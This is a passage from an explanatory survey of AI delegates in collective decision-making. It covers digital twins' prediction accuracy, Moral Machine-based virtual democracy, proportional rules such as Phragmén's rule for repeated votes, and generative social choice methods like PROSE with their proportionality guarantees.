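Predicting the most common answer for everyone gets every person with a minority view wrong. Predictions based on demographic traits improved on that by only about one percentage point. Using interviews and surveys together closed roughly two thirds of the gap to the consistency of people's own answers. It also closed 57% of the gap between simulated and real people in how widely answers varied, and 60% of the gap in ideological sorting, where simulated people's opinions follow their ideology more closely than real people's do.

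Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographic traits, so training on other people's answers did not make up for having little information about the person. The Brazilian models had the same disadvantage because they predicted each person's choices from traits alone.

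Richer data did not help predict choices in economic games played for real money. The data may need to cover subjects close to the decision, which could also explain why the twins with 500 answers gained so little on new and varied topics. For a budget vote, a few questions about local projects might help a delegate more than a long personality test.

Smaller studies also found that models' answers vary less than people's. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), models given seven demographic facts about each person produced answers about retirement that clustered near the average and missed the extremes. Adding about 175 of each person's survey answers reduced the error in the overall distribution of answers by 29% on average, but some clustering remained.

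Comparing group averages can miss this loss. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found no significant differences in trust in the health care system by age, gender or education, either among people or among their digital twins. But the twins' answers clustered more tightly around the middle, so they underrepresented people with very high or very low trust within every group.

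Models can also flatten differences between groups. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims varied with traits such as ethnicity, education and party. Agents with matching demographic profiles were more accurate than people in every group, and their accuracy hardly varied between groups. This uniformity helps when a question has a correct answer, but in a vote on preferences it would hide the disagreements the vote is meant to settle.

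### Predicting a preference and representing a person

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) object to AI representatives even if the AI predicts people's votes accurately. They argue that democracy matters partly because citizens take part in it themselves, and that people don't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent.

They also object that most such systems treat preferences as fixed. A model extrapolates from an initial survey, and the person has no chance to reconsider. Consulting people repeatedly could solve this, but Lazar and Manuali think the deeper problem is that the person never meets anyone who disagrees. Such a meeting can change someone's mind, which they value both for its own sake and because it produces better-considered preferences.

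Delegates built from a survey taken before a campaign can especially disadvantage small minorities. If 15 of 100 voters want project D and the quota is 20, they can gain a claim to it by persuading five others during the campaign. The delegates would still include only 15 supporters, so a proportional rule, applied correctly, would give the group no claim.

The objection also concerns the losers, who need clear reasons to accept a result. Lazar and Manuali doubt that people would accept a defeat decided by a system they cannot inspect. That argument is strongest when a language model makes the collective decision itself. If delegates only fill in ballots and a public rule such as equal shares counts them, anyone can check the count, and voters can check their own ballots. But they cannot check everyone else's, so a minority could still suspect that other people's delegates had drifted.

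The best reply compares AI delegates with what they would replace. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that politicians often represent voters poorly and that AI agents could follow people's preferences more faithfully, and conclude that "the experiment is worth running". For many people the realistic alternative is a politician's vote or no vote at all, and many of those who do vote on a budget fill in the ballot alone. A delegate that drafts a ballot, shows it to the voter and accepts corrections would take little away from these people. But checking the draft takes some of the time the delegate was supposed to save, and people who never check it get only its prediction of their vote.

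The reply is weaker when delegates deliberate, because exchanging views is much of the purpose of deliberation. Jarrett and colleagues propose testing whether delegates leave people's payoffs from the outcome unchanged, but this test does not count what people would have learned from each other. Lazar and Manuali also question whether AI agents would be as varied in their thinking as the citizens they represent, which researchers can examine in a live system such as Habermolt. Lazar and Manuali think deliberating agents could in principle be designed to preserve the benefits of debate, but that this would require both a virtual political sphere where the agents could challenge each other and accurate predictions of what each person wants.

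## Moral Machine voters: delegates that decide many times over

A voter can check a delegate's draft ballot before a single budget vote, but not before each of thousands of daily decisions or in the second before a car crash. Virtual democracy, which is designed for such cases, trains a preference model on a sample of each person's choices, and the models then vote on every new case. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) lists prototypes for allocating donated food, running kidney exchanges and deciding whom a driverless car should spare. Because the same delegates vote repeatedly, a minority that loses one decision may lose all of them. But repeated decisions also let groups take turns getting the outcome they prefer, which is impossible in a single vote.

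### From 1.3 million voters to one formula

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) introduced the driverless-car system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should sacrifice. About 1.3 million people had made 18.3 million choices, or roughly 14 each.

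The system describes each option by a list x of 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 kinds, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. A person's model is a list of weights β, one per feature, and its score for an option is β·x. The probability that the person prefers x to another option z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in scores into a probability. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the weights that made each person's answers most likely.

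A car cannot consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so the researchers averaged all the weights into one summary model, β̄. The car would choose the option with the highest β̄·x. To test the summary model, they compared its choices with those of the Borda count on rankings sampled from the individual models. The Borda count gives an option m − j points for each ranking that places it jth out of m. The two methods chose the same option in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

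With two options, the Borda count is majority rule. The test therefore counts a decision as correct when it follows the majority, even if the same minority loses every time.

The individual models were probably inaccurate too. In simulations with 20 voters, models produced the right collective winner 84% of the time when trained on 30 choices per voter, and 92% when trained on 100. Moral Machine had about 14 choices per voter from which to estimate 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise to cancel out in the average, but averaging does not make any one person's delegate more accurate. In the food donation project, where many voters answered up to 100 questions, the models correctly predicted about 90% of their choices.

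### How averaging shrinks a minority's share

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analysed this averaging for a population of two groups, where members of the same group agree. A group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and only its direction affects decisions. If cases vary evenly in all directions, two groups whose arrows are at an angle θ disagree on a share θ/180° of choices between two options. The averaged arrow lies between them. The minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by θ.

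Under averaging, the more a minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller its share of disputed cases. For a minority of 40%, this formula gives 37% of those cases when θ is 90°, 26% at 150° and 11% at 170°. If the groups want exact opposites, the minority wins nothing, because its arrow shortens the majority's without changing its direction.

The result is worse if groups misreport their preferences. The majority can always choose a report that makes the average point in the same direction as its true preferences, so it wins every disputed case in any stable outcome. Peters describes the objection as a majority prevailing at every future decision, but with honest reports this happens only when the groups have exactly opposite preferences.

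Feffer and colleagues also considered alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using one randomly chosen person's preferences is proportional on average and also rewards honesty, though economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance.

### Taking turns with Phragmén's rule

A voting rule that keeps a record of past decisions can be proportional without a lottery. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies a fixed set of voters who make decisions over T rounds. In each round, voters approve some of the available options and the rule selects one. The options can change between rounds.

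Phragmén's rule adapts easily to this setting. It still picks the option that keeps loads lowest, but divides each unit of load among the option's supporters, starting with those who carry the least.

Suppose ten delegates vote in ten rounds, and in every round six approve one option and four approve another. Each majority win adds 1/6 (2/12) to the load of each of the six voters, while each minority win adds 1/4 (3/12) to the load of each of the four.

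| Round | Majority's load if it wins (twelfths) | Minority's load if it wins (twelfths) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Majority |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Minority |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Majority |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Majority (tie) |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | Minority |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | Majority |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | Minority |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | Majority |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | Majority (tie) |
| 10 | 14 | 12 | Minority |

The majority wins six rounds and the minority four, however ties are broken. With majority voting in each round, the majority would win all ten.

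Chandak and colleagues prove that Phragmén's rule satisfies a version of PJR for repeated decisions, which Peters calls strong PJR. If a group with 30% of the voters agrees on some option in every round, then in at least 30% of rounds, rounded down to a whole number, at least one member must approve the decision.

The proof adds up the voters' loads and reaches a contradiction. Suppose a group S of at least ℓn/T voters agrees in every round but is satisfied fewer than ℓ times. Its members carry at most ℓ − 1 units between them, so choosing their common option would leave each with no more than ℓ/|S|. The rule chooses a different option only if that option's load is equal or lower. So voters outside the group can take on at most (n − |S|) × ℓ/|S| units in the rounds the group loses, which is no more than T − ℓ. But the group loses at least T − ℓ + 1 rounds, and each adds one unit, which contradicts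 this bound.

Phragmén's rule needs no information about future rounds, so its guarantee holds whenever the series stops. That suits standing delegates, whose work may have no planned end. Equal shares requires knowing the number of rounds in advance, and Proportional Approval Voting requires all the ballots in advance. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) cites a proof that no rule that decides round by round, as standing delegates must, can satisfy the stronger axiom EJR for groups that agree only in some rounds.

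*Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) shows that proportionality is also computationally harder to check over a series of decisions than in a single election with several winners. The quick count that tests a single election for JR has no general equivalent for repeated decisions.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested proportional rules on the Moral Machine data. Since most people had answered only 13 questions, they trained one model for each of 197 countries instead of one per person. For comparison, they also trained a single pooled model on 100 answers from each country. The test had 100 rounds with 100 options each, and each country's model approved only its favourite option in each round. They drew the options from the 500 on which the countries disagreed most, because the models mostly agreed on randomly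 chosen options.

The majoritarian baseline was approval voting, which picks the most approved option in each round. Peters's later summary describes this baseline as a Borda-style rule and the models as individual. Approval voting and the pooled model made the same decision in 84% of rounds. Both agreed less often with the five rules that aim for proportionality, including Phragmén's rule, equal shares and Proportional Approval Voting. Under those five rules, countries' satisfaction was much more equal by the Gini coefficient, and the country at the 25th percentile was satisfied more often.

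The pooled model behaved much more like a majority vote than a proportional blend of countries' views, even though it had learned from equal numbers of answers from every country. The experiment does not show how individuals fared. If 30% of people in every country shared a view, all 197 models could vote against it, and no voting rule could then let that view win some of the time.

### Why a later rule cannot undo pooling

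Pooling is an extreme form of homogenization, because it replaces everyone's delegate with the same one. Suppose 100 people each receive a copy of a pooled model. The delegates cast identical ballots, so they form one cohesive group that is entitled to every decision. The outcome satisfies every axiom when applied to the delegates' ballots, even if 40 of the 100 people never get what they want.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their summary model, changing the voting rule afterwards makes no difference if the rule treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in the rankings. All such rules, including the Borda count and plurality voting, accept the option with the highest β̄·x. Noothigattu and colleagues considered this an advantage.

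A single model can still be proportional if its designers combine individual models in the right way. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) replace the ordinary average with the angular mean, the arrow that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. With a 60% majority and a 40% minority, the angular mean lies 40% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, so the minority wins 40% of disputes. For any number of groups, they prove that each group agrees with at least its population share of the model's comparisons in the long run, provided that cases vary evenly in all directions. This guarantee is weaker than a proportional share of disputes, because undisputed comparisons also count.

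The angular mean also gives the same answer whenever the same case comes up, so in the ten-round example, where one dispute repeats, it would favor the same group every time. Its proportionality depends on variety among the cases, while Phragmén's rule can favor different groups in different rounds even when the cases are identical.

Baharav and colleagues also compared rules on 137 models built from Moral Machine data. The table converts their scores into the share of comparisons on which the worst-off model agreed with the collective ranking. Each model was entitled to agreement on 1/137 of the comparisons, or 0.7%.

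| Rule | All features | The two features with most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 81% | 0.3% |
| Angular mean | 81% | 1.4% |
| Borda count | 81% | 3.3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 81% | 22% |

Proportional Sequential Borda reduces voters' weight after they help an option to win, much as Phragmén's rule does with load. On the full data, the choice of rule hardly mattered because the models were so similar, with an average angle of 21° between them. This could mean that people largely agree on these dilemmas, or that the models understate people's differences. The Borda count gave every model its share on the full data, but when the researchers selected small sets of voters with sharply opposed views, it often gave some of them less than their share.

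Individual models can also lose minority preferences without any pooling. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict missing votes on online deliberation platforms. They found that models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall structure of people's preferences.

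### Errors that stay on the record

When a rule takes past decisions into account, the effects of delegates' mistakes also carry over into later rounds. Suppose in the ten-round example that the four minority delegates know nothing about their voters for the first five rounds. If they abstain, the majority wins all five rounds and each of its voters carries a load of 10/12, while the minority's voters carry none. Once the delegates start voting correctly, the minority wins four of the remaining five rounds, which is its full share of the ten.

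If the delegates instead copy the majority's ballot during the first five rounds, all ten voters share the load equally, at 6/12 each. The minority then wins only two of the remaining five rounds, because the rule counts its members as satisfied with five decisions they opposed and never compensates them for those decisions.

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes using delegates when voters miss some rounds in an open-ended series of votes. But under Phragmén's rule, an absent group can catch up later without a delegate.

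### Groups that agree only sometimes

PJR guarantees less to groups that agree in only some rounds. A group with 30% of voters that agrees in half the rounds is entitled to 15% of the decisions. Chandak and colleagues show that this guarantee cannot be made much stronger, because if the group size that PJR requires were even slightly smaller, no series of decisions could meet the requirement in some cases.

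Equal shares, which satisfies EJR in a single election, can leave such groups with no decisions at all. In one of their examples, 100 voters face ten rounds. Seventy always agree, while the other 30 agree for seven rounds and then each want something different. Equal shares gives the majority the first seven rounds, which uses up the majority's money. The 30 still have theirs, but no longer agree on anything to spend it on. The usual ways of filling the last three rounds give them to the majority too, although PJR entitles the 30 to two decisions.

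Delegates' errors can make a united group look like one that agrees only sometimes. Suppose 40 of 100 people always agree with one another, and each of their delegates independently votes for the group's choice 95% of the time. All 40 delegates vote for that choice in only 13% of rounds (0.95⁴⁰), so PJR guarantees the group just 5% of decisions. If the same two delegates were always wrong and the other 38 always right, the guarantee would be 38%. Phragmén's rule would probably give the group about 38% in both cases, because its choice gets that share of the ballots on average. The formal guarantee is therefore a poor predictor of the result for groups with scattered errors.

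### Decisions that differ in weight

PJR counts every round equally, so a minority could win four minor decisions out of ten while the majority wins the six important ones. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) points out that JR, PJR and EJR do not ensure representation in any particular round. It describes a stronger axiom, EJR+, under which a large enough group must either get its proportional share overall or be represented in every round in which its members agree. Even under EJR+, a group that gets its share overall can still lose the decision it cares about most.

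Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance, and note that some may matter more to certain minorities. Delegates would then have to predict both which option their voters prefer and how much each decision matters to them. The order of decisions can also affect the result. In the ten-round example, an official who knew the pattern could schedule the most important decision for round 1, 3 or 6, when the majority wins.

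### When taking turns is unacceptable

For some decisions, letting groups take turns deciding in proportion to their size would be wrong even if every delegate were accurate. If 5% of voters wanted cars to spare men before women, a proportional rule could let them decide one crash in 20. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether gender and profession should influence who lives.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size, used to rule out options before anyone chooses among the rest. Under the basic rule, a group with 30% of voters can block an option if every member disapproves of it and they all prefer the same alternatives to it, provided those alternatives make up more than 70% of the list. With 20 options, every member must rank the same 15 or more above the one they want to block.

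A veto protects people from the outcomes they find worst, whereas taking turns gives them some of the outcomes they like best. A veto also requires delegates to know what their voters could not accept, which may not be clear from a record of ordinary choices. Voters who approve an option cannot help block it, so if a delegate wrongly approves one for its voter, the remaining group may be too small to use its veto.

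## Generative social choice: AI-written statements with a proportionality guarantee

The delegates discussed so far voted on prepared lists of options, but many public questions have no such list. Residents telling a city what to improve, or survey respondents explaining how society should deal with abortion, produce pages of free text. Somebody has to reduce this text to a few statements, which may leave out a minority's view.

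Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a method with a formal guarantee against this. It takes the written opinions of n people and produces a slate of k statements, each representing an equal share of the people. Other systems, including Blair and Larson's (2026) search method in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, look for a single consensus statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls generative social choice the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation.

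The system is a deliberation aid, since people write their own opinions. But it also predicts how each person would rate statements they have never seen, and these predictions serve as the ballots a delegate would cast. If the predictions are wrong, a minority can lose its place on the slate.

### Two queries to a language model

The method treats every possible statement on the topic as a candidate. Nobody could list them all, so the algorithm finds candidates by sending a language model two kinds of queries. The notation uᵢ(α) denotes how accurately and completely statement α captures person i's view.

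- The discriminative query DISC(i, α) returns uᵢ(α). The model predicts how well a given statement fits a given person.
- The generative query GEN(S, r) returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among a set of people S is as high as possible. The model writes a statement for the r members of S who can best agree on one.

Fish and colleagues prove that their algorithm represents people proportionally if the model answers both queries perfectly. The proof does not depend on any particular model, so it will still apply to better ones. They then measure how close a real model comes to answering perfectly.

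### Balanced justified representation

The axiom they prove is balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate W satisfies it if there is a matching ω that assigns each person i to one statement ω(i) on the slate, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group S, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

1. |S| ≥ n/k
2. uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
3. uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

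With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. BJR fails if, for example, 20 or more people would all rate the same other statement 5 or higher, but each rate their own assigned statement below 5. The other statement can be anything someone could write, including one the model didn't generate.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, show why the matching has to be balanced. Suppose nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each side satisfies an unbalanced version of the axiom, because everyone has a statement they fully agree with, but a reader would conclude that opinion is evenly split. Balanced matching requires the majority's statements to fill nine tenths of the space.

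Fish and colleagues also explain why they did not use extended justified representation (EJR). In their example, two statements must be chosen for two people. Each person has a statement that fits them perfectly (a rating of 3) and the other person not at all (0), and both people rate two vague statements at 2. EJR adds up each person's ratings for the whole slate, so it favours the two vague statements, which give each person 4 points instead of 3. BJR counts only each person's rating of the statement assigned to them, so it requires the two specific ones. BJR implies JR, but in general it neither implies nor follows from PJR or EJR.

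### How the algorithm selects statements

The algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. It uses the generative query to get the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. It adds this statement to the slate.
3. It uses the discriminative query to find the n/k remaining people who rate the statement highest, assigns them to it and sets them aside.
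4. It repeats these steps until the slate has k statements and nobody is left.

This guarantees BJR when the answers are perfect. Suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement α at θ or higher. At the start of the first round in which the algorithm sets aside a member of this group, the whole group is still present, so the generative query could return α, whose (n/k)-th highest rating is at least θ. The statement it does return must therefore also have an (n/k)-th highest rating of at least θ. Everyone set aside in that round, including the group member, rates their statement at θ or higher, so the group does not meet the third condition.

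The generative query has to cover everyone who remains, which is difficult when thousands of people take part. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 people and five statements, no algorithm can guarantee BJR if each query covers only 16 people, because statements that suit just those 16 can be chosen over one that everybody likes. Their proof relies on an artificial set of opinions in which every small group has a statement that nobody else likes. If opinions have more structure than that, a random sample of people is enough to satisfy BJR with high probability, and the sample size does not grow with the population.

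### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited a sample of 100 US residents that matched the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. The participants answered four open questions, summarised their position in three sentences, and rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

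To test the discriminative query, the researchers hid one of a person's five ratings and had the model predict it from the rest of the person's answers. Over 500 predictions, the mean error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Order matters more than exact values because the algorithm would choose the same slate if all ratings were stretched or compressed in the same way. The model was almost as accurate (83.3%) when both ratings were for the same statement, so its accuracy did not come only from telling popular statements from unpopular ones. These are averages over all participants, and Fish and colleagues say the model's biases against particular groups and viewpoints still need study.

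The generative query was harder because GPT-4o was poor at finding people who could agree on a statement, though it was good at writing one for them. So the researchers used clustering to find like-minded groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. In a test with 1,000 random groups of four people, they compared statements by the rating of the least satisfied member. A GPT-4o statement beat all four members' own statements 61.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than theirs. But these ratings were the model's own predictions, so the test would miss any error that affected both the predictions and the writing.

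The final slate had three statements that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision, one that it should be illegal in most cases, and one in between. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote five statements from a single prompt containing everyone's answers. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated all ten statements. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

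| People's ratings of their assigned statement | Algorithm's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Below "well" (under 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

On this topic, 84 of the 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the algorithm's slate, compared with 78 for the single prompt, which has no proportionality guarantee. The six-person gap could be due to chance.

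A slate can get high ratings and still violate BJR, for example if 80 of 100 people were delighted and the other 20 shared a view that the slate left out. The pilot's figure of 84 rules out violations at the "excellently" level or lower in the fresh sample, because only 16 people rated their statement below "excellently" and a violation needs at least 20. A violation at the top level is still possible, but at least 20 of the 46 people who gave less than the top rating would have to agree on another statement that captures their view "exceptionally". The single-prompt slate left 22 people below "excellently", so its ratings do not rule out a violation at that level.

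Fish and colleagues looked for violations by testing whether any statement from one slate was a valid objection to the other. The largest group objecting to the algorithm's slate had five members, who preferred a total ban on abortion. The largest group objecting to the single-prompt slate had nine. Both are well below 20, but people had rated only ten statements and BJR covers every possible statement, so Fish and colleagues "cannot conclusively answer" whether either slate satisfies the axiom.

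The theorem also applies to the 100 people whose opinions went into the slate, but they never rated the slate itself. As a rough check, the researchers matched each of them to the example statement they had rated highest. About 60 preferred one of two pro-choice statements, 17 wanted abortion restricted to certain circumstances, and 15 wanted it to be illegal. These figures fit the slate well. The remaining eight wanted abortion allowed in the first trimester and restricted afterwards. No statement on the slate expresses their view, and eight people are too few for BJR to guarantee them one.

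The single-prompt slate did include a time limit, as well as a total ban. It covered five different positions, while the three pro-choice statements on the algorithm's slate were nearly interchangeable. Proportionality can cause this kind of repetition, since a view that 60% of people hold should get three of the five places.

### Statement lengths and imperfect answers

The original theorem assumes perfect answers and counts all statements equally, whatever their length. Boehmer and colleagues change both assumptions. A statement α now has a length of c(α) words, and the slate has a budget of B words. Each of the n people controls B/n words, so a statement needs c(α) × n/B supporters, the same quota as for a project in participatory budgeting.

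Four parameters describe the model's errors:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating, for any person and any statement.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the best possible number of supporters that the model's statement is sure to reach.
- δ is how far those supporters' ratings may fall below the level requested.
- μ, also between 0 and 1, covers the model's tendency to write less than it is allowed to. Given a limit of x words, it finds only statements as good as the best one of about μx words.

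For the generative query, let supp(α, S, ℓ) be the number of people in S who rate α at ℓ or higher. If the algorithm requests a statement of at most x words for level ℓ, the model's answer α* must satisfy

supp(α*, S, ℓ − δ) ≥ γ × max supp(α, S, ℓ),

where the maximum is over all statements of at most μx words, rounded up. Perfect answers mean β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

The approximate axiom, (b, d)-costBJR, has two measures of how far a slate may fall short. As before, there must be a balanced matching, now with c(α) × n/B people for each statement. No group S, statement α and rating θ may meet all three of these conditions:

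1. |S| ≥ d × c(α) × n/B, with c(α) × n/B rounded up
2. uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
3. uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ − b for every i in S

A group now has a valid objection only if it is d times the usual size and each member's assigned statement scores more than b points below θ. Setting b = 0 and d = 1 gives the exact axiom.

The new algorithm starts at the highest rating level and requests statements of various lengths. When a statement has enough predicted supporters for its length, the algorithm adds it and sets those supporters aside. When no such statement is left, it moves down a level. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the result satisfies (b, d)-costBJR with b = 2β + δ and d = 1/(γμ). The algorithm does not require the size of the errors as an input.

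Prediction errors count twice. If the model underrates a good statement by β, the algorithm finds it only after moving down to a lower level. By then, the algorithm may have assigned people to a statement that the model overrates by β.

Suppose ratings run from 1 to 6, with β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9. Then b = 3 and d = 1/0.72, or about 1.39. In a population of 100, a group that wants a statement filling a fifth of the slate needs 28 members instead of 20 to be guaranteed protection, and even then its members may end up three points short. If β is 2 instead, b is 5, which is the largest possible shortfall on this scale, so the guarantee no longer rules out anything.

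Without more accurate models, a better algorithm could not improve these bounds much. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm relying on such queries can guarantee a smaller b than 2β + δ. In their proof, every statement the model returns gets the same predicted rating from everyone, so the algorithm cannot identify the one that an overlooked group would like. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a d of |W|/(μ(γ|W| + 1)), where |W| is the number of statements on the slate. With the same γ and μ as above, this is 1.11 for five statements and 1.31 for 20, and it approaches 1.39 as the slate grows.

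In simulations by Boehmer and colleagues, violations of the exact axiom were on average much smaller than the theorem allows. They simulated 60 people with random positions on five issues and ratings that could range from −7.5 to 12.5. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, 45% of slates violated the axiom, rising to 100% with β = δ = 2 and γ = μ = 0.7. However, the simulated errors were random, not one-sided.

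### The PROSE experiments

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) is a practical implementation of this algorithm and also uses GPT-4o. It needs only one piece of free text per person. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each slate had about 160 words, so each reviewer controlled about two words and each Bowling Green participant about four.

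They compared PROSE with four baselines. One gave GPT-4o only the topic in a single prompt, and another also included people's texts. A third grouped people by the similarity of their texts and gave each group a statement in proportion to its size. The fourth was a version of PROSE with five statements of unlimited length, which follows Fish and colleagues' original idea.

The people who wrote the texts were not available to rate the slates, so GPT-4o scored how well each person's assigned statement fit them, from 1 to 6. The scoring prompt was different from the one in PROSE and more expensive. The table shows the average score, followed by the share of 100 sampled statements that were valid objections to the slate under the exact axiom.

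| Method | Birth control, evenly spread ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42; 19% | 3.87; 14% | 3.39; 10% | 3.54; 5% |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05; 31% | 3.11; 34% | 3.20; 20% | 2.76; 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14; 30% | 3.28; 23% | 3.02; 17% | 2.79; 37% |
| One prompt with texts | 2.76; 65% | 3.10; 36% | 2.75; 39% | 3.06; 13% |
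| One prompt, topic only | 2.58; 68% | 2.77; 41% | 3.15; 19% | 2.54; 32% |

PROSE had the highest average score and the fewest objections on all four datasets. Its lead in average score was statistically significant except on the obesity reviews, where its advantage over the five-statement version (p = 0.22) and the topic-only prompt (p = 0.053) could be due to chance. The lowest-scoring quarter of people also did better under PROSE, which Boehmer and colleagues take as a sign that it represents minority opinions well.

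However, a single valid objection violates the axiom, and PROSE's slates had between 5 and 19 among the 100 statements sampled. A different matching of people to statements might remove some of them, since the researchers used the one PROSE had produced. For the two single-prompt methods, they computed the best matching from the evaluation scores, which favoured those baselines. But the sampled statements all came from PROSE's own run, so it had already considered them as candidates, which probably reduced the number of objections to its slate.

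The scores themselves are uncertain. Boehmer and colleagues checked them using 51 people who had voted on other participants' comments in the full Bowling Green dataset. The PROSE prompt and the evaluation prompt each gave higher average scores to comments a person had liked than to those they had disliked for 84% of people, and each failed this test for the other eight. Boehmer and colleagues consider the two prompts relatively independent because the sizes of the score gaps had a correlation of only 0.13. But both prompts failed for four of the same people, when about one would be expected if the failures were independent. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some people are hard for GPT-4o to model with either prompt, and the evaluation would then miss some of PROSE's mistakes about them.

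### One badly modelled minority

Because β is the largest error for any person, poor predictions for a few people can weaken the guarantee for everyone. If the model predicts 92 people perfectly and is wrong by three points about the other eight, b is at least 6 for all 100, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 6. The slate may still represent the 92 well, but the theorem no longer ensures it.

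An average error, such as the 0.93 points Fish and colleagues measured in their pilot, can hide this problem. Suppose 75 of 100 people would rate a majority statement at 6 and a minority statement at 0, while the other 25 would do the reverse. All 100 would rate a vague compromise at 2. The model predicts every rating correctly, except that it predicts the majority's ratings for 8 of the 25. Its average error is then 8 × 6/100 = 0.48 points for each of the two opposed statements, about half the pilot's error.

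The algorithm assigns 20 people to each statement, but only 17 are predicted to support the minority statement. Majority statements, with 83 predicted supporters, win the first four rounds. That leaves the 17 and three predicted majority members, and the algorithm picks the statement whose lowest rating among these 20 is highest. The compromise wins with a lowest rating of 2, because every other statement would get a 0 from at least one of them. The slate satisfies BJR on the predicted ratings. On the true ratings, 25 people would give the minority statement a 6, and none of them rates anything on the slate above 2, so the slate violates BJR however people are matched to statements.

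Variable lengths would reduce the damage. In Boehmer and colleagues' version, the 17 predicted supporters could get a minority statement that uses 17% of the words, as long as a shorter text expresses their view equally well. The minority's share of the slate would fall from 25% to 17% instead of disappearing. The exact axiom would still fail, because the eight misjudged people would be entitled to the missing 8%, but the loss would be proportional to the error. Even a single person's share can be enough for a statement. PROSE's Bowling Green slate includes "Fund arts education now", whose four words are exactly one person's share.

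Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be biased towards some viewpoints, either by mispredicting ratings or by writing too many or too few statements of one kind. They intend PROSE to inform decisions, not to automate them. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, is more sceptical and lists Fish and colleagues' work among systems built on the assumption that language models can integrate conflicting perspectives. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the agents' starting views were about a third as diverse as those in human citizens' assemblies. This evidence is only indirect, because generative social choice starts from real people's texts and uses a fixed algorithm to decide whose views get space. It is more relevant to the predicted ratings, since a model that underestimates how much people differ will overlook small groups.

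Later work has the same weakness. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that answer contentious questions by consulting a few simulated people. Its method predicts what every simulated person would say, then selects a proportional set to consult. It represents views as directions, so a small angle between two views means agreement and 90° means they are unrelated. If every member of a large enough group is within 20° of some view, and predictions and simulations are perfect, the group is guaranteed answers within 20° of at least one member's view. With errors, this limit rises by twice the largest simulation error plus four times the largest prediction error. If both errors are 10°, the limit is 20 + 20 + 40 = 80°, which is close to the 90° of unrelated views.

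No one can observe the simulation error directly, because it depends on what people really think. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore tested their method only against the simulated people's answers. The share of questions on which it achieved proportional representation fell as the number of people consulted rose from three to ten. They tentatively suggest that smaller groups are more sensitive to prediction errors. With three people consulted, a group must make up a third of the population to have a claim to representation, but with ten it needs only a tenth.

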